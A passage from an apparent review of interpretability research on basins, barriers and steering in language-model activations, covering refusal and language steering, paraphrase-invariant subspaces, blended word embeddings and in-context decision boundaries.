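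The circle has radius ||x||, so the activation moves ||x|| per radian at every angle. By the chain rule, the speed is ||x|| · ||Jt||, where J is the Jacobian of f and t is the unit tangent vector to the circle. Since ||x|| is constant, the speed varies only with ||Jt||, the layers' sensitivity to movement along the circle. The GPT-2 Large experiments did not include this measurement along the path.

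For example, if ||x|| is 10, a rotation of 1° moves the activation by 0.17. If that step moves the output by 0.05 at one angle and 0.5 at another, the layers shrink it to about 0.3 of its length at the first angle and stretch it to nearly three times its length at the second.

A basin is the part of the circle around a minimum of the speed, and a barrier is a peak between two minima. Unlike plateaus in Nonaka's definition, basins don't depend on a chosen radius. But finding a basin means little by itself, because any speed that varies around a closed loop has a minimum. Even a linear function can produce two basins, by turning the circle into an ellipse. The output then moves slowest at the two ends of the long axis, with a peak between them on either side. These minima are exactly half a turn apart, so two minima closer together than that require a nonlinear function.

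To draw maps instead of curves, Finlayson and colleagues colour each point on a sphere by its expansion, the factor by which the layers enlarge a small patch of the surface. Expansion has the same weakness as the volume element in image classifiers, since it can be low even where the layers stretch the patch strongly in one direction.

### Barriers between almost all natural activations

The barrier between two natural activations is nearly always higher than the barrier between two synthetic ones. The table gives the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) for each of the two kinds of synthetic activation. Here the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen natural pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen synthetic pair, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance. The researchers gave pairs that share a basin a barrier height of 0.

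| Synthetic activations | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution with matching mean and covariance | 0.963 | 0.984 | 0.938 |
| Coordinates shuffled among natural activations | 0.980 | 0.996 | 0.986 |

The AUROC depends only on the order of the barriers, so it doesn't measure their heights, but it does limit how many natural pairs can share a basin. A natural pair that shares a basin has a barrier of 0 and can at best tie with a synthetic pair. If a fraction s of the natural pairs share a basin, the AUROC can't exceed 1 − s/2. The values in the second row therefore allow at most 4% of natural pairs to share a basin in Llama, 0.8% in OLMo and 2.8% in Qwen.

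Maps of spheres through three natural activations in OLMo show the basins packed together in one hemisphere. When the researchers projected the output of a sphere through two natural activations onto a plane, it had two lobes, one for each activation, while the output of a sphere through two synthetic activations had only one.

These comparisons show that the layers respond to natural activations in a special way that the activations' mean and covariance don't explain. The comparisons don't show whether the barriers correspond to categories, because the researchers did not sort these pairs by meaning.

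### Disturbances that shrink in later layers

Finlayson and colleagues call the basins error-correcting because they think later layers move displaced activations back towards natural ones. Part of their evidence is norm growth, the increase in an activation's length as it passes through the model. This test compares natural and synthetic activations without needing a path between two points. In layer 18 of Llama, norm growth distinguishes natural activations from normally distributed synthetic ones with an AUROC of 0.983, and from shuffled ones with an AUROC of 0.998. In some layers there is no difference. In layer 36 of Qwen, for example, the values are 0.478 and 0.503, no better than chance.

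As synthetic activations pass through several layers, their norm growth becomes more like that of natural activations. This is weak evidence that the layers correct them, since two activations can grow in norm at the same rate and have little else in common. Each layer also adds its own output to the residual stream, so the synthetic starting point makes up a shrinking share of the activation even if no layer removes any of it.

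*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) partly avoids this problem by comparing two runs on the same input, one with an added steering vector. Over later layers, the directions of the two activations became more similar again. The difference between the runs, measured along the added vector, shrank roughly exponentially. If later layers had only added the same output to both runs, that difference would have stayed constant. However, the layers may have moved some of the disturbance into other directions, which this measurement would miss.

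Some correction also occurs in undisturbed models. Patrawala and colleagues found that adjacent layers counteract each other's contributions in the Llama 3 and OLMo families. OLMo 7B did not show this pattern at 5% of its training but had begun to by 21%, so the model learns it. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction accordingly.

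But this kind of correction can't be necessary for plateaus, because GPT-2 has plateaus and Patrawala and colleagues did not find the correction there. It may still contribute to the basins in newer models.

### A harmless question that the model refuses

Finlayson and colleagues studied refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They computed the refusal direction by taking activations at the token that ends the user's message and subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. They then mapped the expansion around the activation of every token in a response, with the refusal direction on the vertical axis and a random direction on the horizontal one.

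In the model's answer to "Why is the sky blue?", each activation lies in a basin, and many of the maps show a second, shallower basin in the refusal direction. The maps for "How do I poison someone?", which the model refuses to answer, often show the activations in a deep basin on the refusal side and a shallower basin on the compliance side.

The researchers asked about the sky again, but moved the activation of the response's first token to the speed minimum on the refusal side. The model refused to answer, and the activations of the later tokens tended to lie in the refusal basin, even though the researchers had moved only the first.

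Refusal steering normally adds a smaller vector at every token of the request and the response. If steering works by carrying an activation across a barrier, we would expect one larger move to be enough. But the position of the later activations has a simpler explanation than the shape of the basin. Once a model has begun a refusal, it will most likely continue it, so its activations should lie where those of refusals normally lie, whether or not a barrier keeps them there.

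In this example, the basins matched the model's behaviour rather than the meaning of the request. The question about the sky was harmless, but the activations of the steered response lay with those of a refusal. The model's ordinary mistakes would provide a better test because they require no steering. If basins follow behaviour, the activations should lie in the refusal basin when the model wrongly refuses a harmless request, and in the compliance basin when it wrongly answers a harmful one.

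The published maps cover one harmless and one harmful request, and the paper doesn't report how often other requests behave this way. A map along one chosen direction also shows only one slice through what may be a more complicated region. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that a single direction is enough to control safety refusals, but that several distinct directions work about equally well. For refusals in general contexts, even five directions together fail to capture the variation.

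### English, Chinese and Greek

For languages, the researchers used Llama 3.1 8B and three languages with different scripts, so that one token is usually enough to identify the language the model is writing. They averaged the layer 16 activations over Wikipedia documents in each language. The difference between the averages for two languages is a steering vector, for example from English to Chinese.

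They then mapped the expansion from layer 16 to layer 19 around activations from six documents, two each in English, Chinese and Greek. One axis was the direction from English to Chinese, and the other was the direction from English to Greek, adjusted to be perpendicular to the first. Every map contained three basins, and every activation lay in the one for its own language. According to Finlayson and colleagues, a person can tell the language of each activation by looking at its position.

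The barriers form a T, with English on one side of the crossbar and the other two languages on the other. Finlayson and colleagues think this suggests a hierarchy in which the model first separates English, its main training language, from the rest. Three languages are too few to test this, since the English basin might be large simply because English is common in the training data.

The researchers also compared the basins with the model's output by rotating English and Chinese activations along the English–Chinese direction, with the context removed, and recording the top next token at each point. The speed curves consistently had two basins, one leading to English tokens and the other to Chinese tokens. Saturation in the final softmax can't explain the barrier between them, because the speed curves cover layers 16 to 19 of the 32-layer model.

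This is good evidence that a barrier can coincide with a change in the kind of output. It also suggests that not every decision boundary has a barrier. The researchers marked places where the top token changed to another token of the same script, and these changes can't all have had their own barriers because there were only two basins along the direction.

Crossing this barrier need not change the meaning, as with the language directions in Gemma-2-9B, but here it also changes the script. An experiment with two languages that share a script, such as Spanish and Italian, would test whether the model has separate basins for languages or only for writing systems. Measuring the result would require longer passages, because a single token could often belong to either language.

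### Many basins within one language

In the maps, all English activations appear to share one large basin. This seems to contradict the first experiment, in which at least about 96% of random pairs of natural activations had a barrier between them.

The two results are compatible because the maps are slices of the space that share the same two axes but pass through different activations. Two English activations can occupy corresponding positions on their own maps and still have a barrier between them in a direction that neither map includes.

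Suppose a function has three inputs, the first representing language and the third representing the last word, and its output is most sensitive where either of these crosses zero. A map of the first two inputs shows only the barrier between languages. Two English activations whose last words give the third input opposite signs lie on the same side of that barrier in every such map, but a path between them crosses the barrier where the third input is zero. The "English basin" on the map is therefore a group of basins separated along the third input.

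A barrier alone therefore doesn't show a boundary between categories. If almost every pair of activations has a barrier, we would expect one between a refusal and an answer, or between English and Chinese, even if these categories had no special role in the model. Randomly sampled activations also usually differ in their last token as well as in meaning, which was a problem in the experiments on OLMo and Qwen2 too.

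The consistency of the language maps is harder to explain this way. The steering vectors are differences between averages, so they don't lead from an English activation to any particular Chinese one. Yet the second basin appeared repeatedly along the same direction, and the output there was in the expected script. A useful control would draw the same maps using differences between averages of randomly grouped English documents. If a second basin appeared just as regularly, the language basins would be much less informative.

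Finlayson and colleagues also chose their categories in advance, which limits their maps in the same way it limited the experiment with 33 concepts. They suggest searching for basins without labelled data, with methods such as MELBO.

They also expect a more complicated picture for very similar activations, such as those of the same token in slightly different contexts, which may lie on a continuous low-dimensional surface. Such pairs would best separate meaning from token identity, but testing them would require keeping the context so that the remaining layers can use the surrounding words. Context may also affect the correction. Patrawala and colleagues counted about one additional correction per token for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text, and corrections were most frequent on tokens such as numbers and punctuation, whose interpretation often depends on the words around them.

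### Steering to the bottom of the next basin

If steering moves activations between basins, it should fail when the vector is too short to reach the next basin or so long that it overshoots. The best strength should then vary from token to token. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese with a strength chosen separately for each activation:

1. Find the basin that contains the original activation, using the speed along the steering direction.
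2. Look for other minima in the direction of Chinese, up to a maximum strength, and move the activation to the deepest one.
3. If there is none, look in the opposite direction. If there is a minimum there, don't steer, because the model is often already writing Chinese.
4. If there is no second minimum on either side, use a fixed strength tuned in advance. This happened in fewer than 0.5% of cases.

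They compared this method with two fixed-strength methods. One used the difference between the English and Chinese averages unchanged, and the other used the same vector with its length tuned on 1,000 activations from English Wikipedia. They also tried many strengths for each token and kept the one that best suppressed non-Chinese output, which gives an upper limit on how well any method that changes only the strength can do.

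The test used 10,000 new tokens from English Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web text. The table gives the percentage of cases where the top next token was non-Chinese or Chinese. In the remaining cases, the top token was one that belongs to no particular language, such as punctuation.

| Steering strength | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, other web text | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other web text |
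|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 17.16 | 18.74 | 59.23 | 58.61 |
| Fixed, tuned | 11.18 | 8.18 | 68.07 | 74.81 |
| Bottom of the next basin | 10.55 | 6.61 | 69.10 | 77.94 |
| Best for each token | 4.43 | 3.92 | 79.13 | 82.36 |

Aiming for a basin was better than the tuned strength on every measure, and all the differences were statistically significant. On Wikipedia, it reduced non-Chinese output by 0.63 percentage points. The best possible strengths would have reduced it by 6.75 points, so the basin method closed about 9% of the gap. On other web text, it closed about 37% (1.57 of 4.26 points). When non-Chinese output was measured by the total probability of non-Chinese tokens instead of the top token, the method closed about 23% of the gap on Wikipedia and 45% on other web text.

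Finlayson and colleagues argue that the larger gain on other web text shows that aiming for basins generalises better. But they had tuned the fixed strength on Wikipedia, which put it at a disadvantage on other text. Retuning it on web text would show how much of the gain remains.

The baseline is otherwise strong. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) compared several ways of steering a model's language, including changing individual neurons and using directions from sparse autoencoders. Steering with differences between averages consistently beat the other methods, including prompting, in most of the languages tested.

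The gain still doesn't require basins. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simple model in which each context has one vector h, and a matrix W turns that vector into logits. Steering with strength α along a direction v gives the logits

W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv.

These logits change at a constant rate, Wv, so there are no basins or barriers. Yet as α increases, the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve. The probability of most individual tokens rises to a peak and then falls, and where it peaks depends on the context. In this model too, a strength chosen for each context can work better than a fixed one.

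The researchers observed similar patterns in eleven language models, although some concept curves deviated from the predicted shape. They also proved that at very large strengths, a transformer's output no longer depends on the prompt. Overshooting can therefore harm the output even if the activation stays in the same basin.

The basin hypothesis makes a more specific prediction, because it uses the speed of hidden activations to predict which strength will work, without checking which token the model outputs. The improvement shows that the speed minima carry some information about which strengths will work, but not that they carry more than a simpler measurement would. One simpler method is to move every activation to the average position of Chinese activations along the steering direction, which also gives each token its own strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues mention several existing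 methods that adapt the strength to the input, but Finlayson and colleagues compared their method only with fixed strengths.

Most of the gap on Wikipedia also remains. Even the best strength leaves some non-Chinese output, mainly where the next token has to complete a partly written word, but the basin method leaves more than twice as much. So for many tokens, either the bottom of the next basin is not the best target, or the straight direction from English to Chinese doesn't lead to the right part of that basin.

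The basin test also counts a Chinese character as a success even if it is unrelated to the English sentence. The improvement is therefore in the script of the next token, and the test doesn't show whether the meaning is preserved. *CLaS-Bench* scores both the language of the output and its relevance, since a method can produce the right language but irrelevant text.

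## Paraphrase, negation and blended words in language models

Janiak and colleagues judged for themselves which of their prompts were similar in meaning. Other researchers have fixed the meaning in advance, either by making edits that keep or change it or by using questions with known answers. They can therefore test whether a model responds to a change in meaning or only to how far its activations move. But they have not located plateaus, because they measure how much an output or a later activation changes, usually between two inputs, without looking for a transition in between.

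### Paraphrases and changed questions

In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) built 1,400 groups of sentences, each around one original such as "What is the official language of France?" Each group has 20 paraphrases ("Which language holds official status in France?"), ten questions with a changed detail ("What is the national currency of France?") and ten on another subject. They recorded last-token activations in nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

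For each group and layer, they looked for directions in which the activation moves a lot when the meaning changes but little when it doesn't. Let Δ be the difference between the activations for an edited sentence and the original. Averaging ΔΔᵀ over the paraphrases gives a matrix P, and averaging it over the changed questions gives a matrix C. For a unit vector v, vᵀPv is the average squared movement along v under paraphrasing. The method finds the directions with the largest ratio

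λ(v) = vᵀCv / (vᵀPv + ε).

The researchers used half of each group to find the directions and kept the other half for testing. Ten paraphrases can move an activation in at most ten independent directions, but most of these models have 4,096 dimensions, so the denominator would be zero in most directions without the small constant ε.

The top directions, usually 32, span the "invariant" subspace, and everything perpendicular to it is the "nuisance" subspace. Each activation is the sum of an invariant part and a nuisance part.

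Only about 1% to 2% of the squared difference between the average activations of two groups lay in the nuisance subspace. The researchers compared their method with principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the directions of greatest variation regardless of meaning, and with contrastive PCA, which uses the difference between C and a multiple of P instead of their ratio. Across five layers of a Llama model, the share left outside the chosen subspace was below 1% for their method, 2% to 7% for contrastive PCA and 56% to 97% for PCA.

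They then replaced one part of an activation with the same part from another sentence, called the donor, and let the model finish its computation. The table gives the KL divergence between the original and new predictions of Llama 3 8B. Results for the other models were broadly similar.

| Donor | Invariant part replaced | Nuisance part replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.040 | 0.138 |
| Changed question, same group | 0.360 | 0.114 |
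| Sentence from another group | 0.986 | 0.07–0.08 |

The differences in the invariant column could reflect the model's response to meaning or just the size of each swap. The method selects directions along which paraphrases barely move activations, so a swap with a paraphrase is probably a much shorter move than a swap with a changed question. For small moves, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so a move three times as long could produce a ninefold difference. Dasgupta and colleagues report no swaps of equal length, so their results don't separate the effect of meaning from the effect of size.

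Swapping in a paraphrase's nuisance part changed the prediction more than swapping in its invariant part did, and about as much as swapping in the nuisance part of a changed question. The researchers conclude that the nuisance subspace probably still contains some information about meaning.

A separate stress test uses edits in which small differences in wording can matter:

- Edits that preserve meaning include harmless typos and reformulations, such as "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is shorter than Alice".
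- Edits that change meaning include negation, role reversal and new quantifiers, as when "Not every student submitted the assignment" becomes "No student submitted the assignment".
- Ambiguous edits include changing "the man who was holding a telescope" to "the man with a telescope" after "I saw".

The nuisance subspace accounted for 1.2% of the squared difference both for meaning-preserving edits at layer 3 and for meaning-changing edits at layer 4. For ambiguous edits, it accounted for 2.3% at layer 3 and 0.8% at layer 4. PCA and contrastive PCA gave higher values in every case, which the researchers count in their method's favour.

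A low value for typos is not clearly a good result. If the measured differences are the edits themselves, a harmless typo should lie mostly in the nuisance subspace and have a high value. If the differences are between groups, the test doesn't measure the response to an edit. Either way, the nearly equal values provide no evidence that the method separates a typo from a negation.

An experimenter could look for plateaus by gradually replacing the invariant part and plotting how a later activation changes. The replacements would come from paraphrases and changed questions, chosen so that their activations are equally far from the original question's.

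### Rewrites that turn a right answer wrong

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* why some rewrites of a question change a model's answer while others, which may move the activation further, don't. They took 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and six published rewrites of each. For example, some rewrites add irrelevant information and others rearrange a sentence. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the original questions correctly but got 193 of their 2,394 rewrites wrong (8%). Gemma 4 31B's failure rate was 7%.

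The researchers predicted these failures from three quantities:

- The margin is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any wrong answer, for the original question.
- The displacement is the distance between the activations for the original and the rewrite at the last token, after layer 52 of Qwen's 64 layers.
- The gain is the same distance after layer 54, divided by the displacement.

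Gain measures sensitivity but differs from the size of the Jacobian. It uses one finite difference between two real inputs and includes whatever the attention blocks bring in from other positions.

With the margin alone, the AUROC for predicting Qwen's failures was 0.869. Adding displacement and gain raised it to 0.953. In Gemma, with a different pair of layers, it rose from 0.787 to 0.910. The researchers had chosen the layers using the same questions, which may inflate these figures somewhat. On ReClor, a test of logical reasoning, the combined score fitted to Qwen's MMLU results reached 0.926, below the 0.956 for the margin alone, but this comparison is based on only 15 failures.

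Comparing rewrites of the same question removes differences in difficulty. Of the questions that Qwen originally answered correctly, 92 had both failed and successful rewrites. In pairs of one failed and one successful rewrite of the same question, the failed one had the larger displacement 68% of the time and the larger gain 78% of the time. The distance moved is therefore informative, but how much the next layers amplify it is more informative. Some of this amplification may be a consequence of the wrong answer rather than its cause, because the model may already favour a different letter by layer 54.

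The effect of moving an activation also depends on the direction. Hu and colleagues took 72 reworded questions that the model had answered wrongly and moved the layer 54 activation for each one halfway towards the activation for the original question. This corrected 51% of the answers, compared with 3% for moves of the same length in random directions.

In another experiment, they kept displacement and gain fixed. They split the difference at layer 54 into a part along the incoming difference and a part perpendicular to it, and changed only the direction of the perpendicular part. Giving a failed rewrite the perpendicular direction of a successful rewrite of the same question corrected 33 of 44 answers (75%), compared with about 39% for matched random directions. The reverse exchange made 34% of correct answers wrong, compared with about 1% for random directions. Displacement and gain together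 therefore don't determine the answer.

This doesn't show that the answer depends on meaning. An AI-assisted check of some MMLU rewrites labeled many as having changed the task. Qwen failed on 8.6% of the rewrites that passed the check and 7.4% of those that didn't, and the score predicted failures about equally well in both groups. The researchers call these labels preliminary, and a human check might sort the rewrites differently.

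Clearer evidence comes from a later experiment, in which the researchers presented new ReClor questions with the answer options in four different orders. They kept 538 rewrites of questions whose original version Qwen answered correctly in every order. Qwen answered 32 of these rewrites incorrectly in at least one order, but it missed 28 of those in only one order and none in all four. If the 32 rewrites had changed what the question asks, we would expect Qwen to miss many of them in every order. Most of the errors instead seem to depend on how the wording combines with the order of the options.

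Hu and colleagues also ran a test similar to an interpolation test. For 187 failed MMLU rewrites, they moved the layer 54 activation in steps towards the original question's activation and measured the average increase in the correct answer's margin.

| Distance covered towards the original | Increase in margin | Share of total increase | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.11 | 23% | 17.6% |
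| 50% | 2.27 | 47% | 51.3% |
| 75% | 3.48 | 73% | 69.0% |
| 100% | 4.79 | 100% | 80.7% |

The margin rises at an almost constant rate, with no sign of a plateau. Since it is a difference between logits, the final softmax doesn't affect it. But averaging can hide sharp transitions, as in the experiment with days of the week, and only ten layers remained to sharpen one. The change is graded on average, but the original and the rewrite could still lie on separate plateaus earlier in the model.

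### A change of form compared with a change of category

*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* tests categories that its author fixed before collecting data. The study gave six models sentences such as "Approximately 12 cases were observed", with numbers from 4 to 20. If activations reflect only quantity, the distance between the activations for two numbers should depend on the difference between the numbers' logarithms. If activations also reflect a category boundary at 10, pairs on opposite sides of it should be farther apart than this difference predicts.

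Adding a fixed extra distance for pairs of numbers on opposite sides of 10 improved the fit in every layer of the main analysis in all six models. The improvement was much larger at 100, where numbers gain a third digit, and was absent at 15, where the number of digits doesn't change.

The effect was also absent between cold and hot temperatures, with the boundary set at about 22°C. The activations showed a boundary where the written form changed, but not where only the verbal category did. The number of tokens can't fully explain this, because the Llama models encode both 9 and 10 as single tokens and still showed the effect.

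The temperature test is weaker evidence than it seems because people disagree about where hot begins, and the models may not use such a boundary when reading a temperature. The study also compares activations only for real inputs and doesn't test points between them. A larger distance between the activations for 9 and 10 may mean that the model stretches the space there, but it doesn't show that the numbers on each side share a plateau.

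### Halfway between apples and bananas

In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) blended the embeddings of two words (the vectors a model first assigns to their tokens) and put the blended embedding into a question. They used six models, including Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

Llama 3's answer to "Are ★ red?", where ★ stands for a blend of "apples" and "bananas", moved smoothly from "yes" to "no" as the blend shifted from "apples" to "bananas". When asked whether ★ are a fruit, it answered "yes" for every blend. The path between the embeddings is the same in both cases, so whether the output changes along it depends on the rest of the prompt. This fits the meanings of the words, since apples and bananas differ in typical colour but are both fruit. It fits the next-token explanation equally well, because the correct answer changes only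 for the first question.

To measure how abrupt such changes are, Marro and colleagues asked four yes-or-no questions about each of 50 pairs of objects. One question concerned a property of both objects, one a property of neither, and the other two a property of only one of them. They blended each pair in 40 steps and divided the steepest slope of the answer's probability by the range that the probability covered. As in the OLMo and Qwen2 experiments, a straight line gives 1, and a jump within a single step would give about 40.

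The average slopes ranged from 5.0 for Llama 3 to 9.3 for Phi 3, with an overall mean of 6.2. At a slope of 6.2, a curve would cover its whole range in about a sixth of the path. The change therefore passes through intermediate values but is far from uniform.

Saturation could produce this steepness without any plateau in the hidden layers. If the logit difference between "yes" and "no" rose steadily from −12.4 to 12.4, the probability would also have a maximum slope of 6.2. The averages also include questions about properties that both objects share or both lack. The answer hardly changes on these questions, so dividing by its tiny range can make small fluctuations look steep. Plotting logits or hidden activations only for questions whose answer changes would be more informative.

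In about 21% of the valid cases, the probability of "yes" or "no" along the path went at least 0.05 outside the range between its values for the two words. When asked for the most common colour of ★, Llama 3 and several other models favoured "green" partway between "apples" and "bananas". Marro and colleagues interpret this as a fruit between the two, with a colour of its own. A simpler possibility is that green is a plausible colour for both fruits and becomes the most likely answer where neither red nor yellow has strong support.

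The blended vectors don't correspond to any word, so this experiment can show where the answer changes but not where a semantic boundary lies. Interpolation in hidden layers has the same limitation.

### Classifying points from examples in the prompt

In an artificial task, the experimenter can know the correct boundary exactly. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, gave models pairs of numbers labelled "Foo" or "Bar" and asked for the label of a new pair. In the simplest task, a straight line separated the two classes. They mapped each model's answers by querying it at every point on a 50 × 50 grid.

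With 128 examples in the prompt, the maps were fragmented for every model tested, including GPT-4o. Small patches of one answer appeared inside the region of the other, even when accuracy on test points was high. For some of the smaller models, reordering the same examples or renaming the labels also moved the boundary.

Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on many such tasks made its boundaries smoother. Training it only on tasks with a straight boundary also helped on tasks with curved boundaries and on tasks with three or four classes. The fragmentation is therefore not a fixed property of the architecture.

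These maps show decision boundaries that differ from the correct ones, but they don't show plateaus. Zhao and colleagues mapped the models' answers and, in some cases, the probabilities of the two labels, but not hidden activations. Neighbouring points on the grid also may not be close inside the model. It receives numbers such as 23 and 24 as different tokens, so an island could come from how the model processes numbers.

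Later research uses larger models. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) contains similar maps for Claude Opus 4.6, based on 60 labelled examples and a 20 × 20 grid, and repeats its comparison with conventional classifiers on Qwen3-235B. Each point on the Claude maps shows the majority answer over ten shuffled query orders, which removes some isolated errors. The coarser grid can also miss small islands. So even a smooth map would not show that answers to single queries have become less fragmented since 2024.
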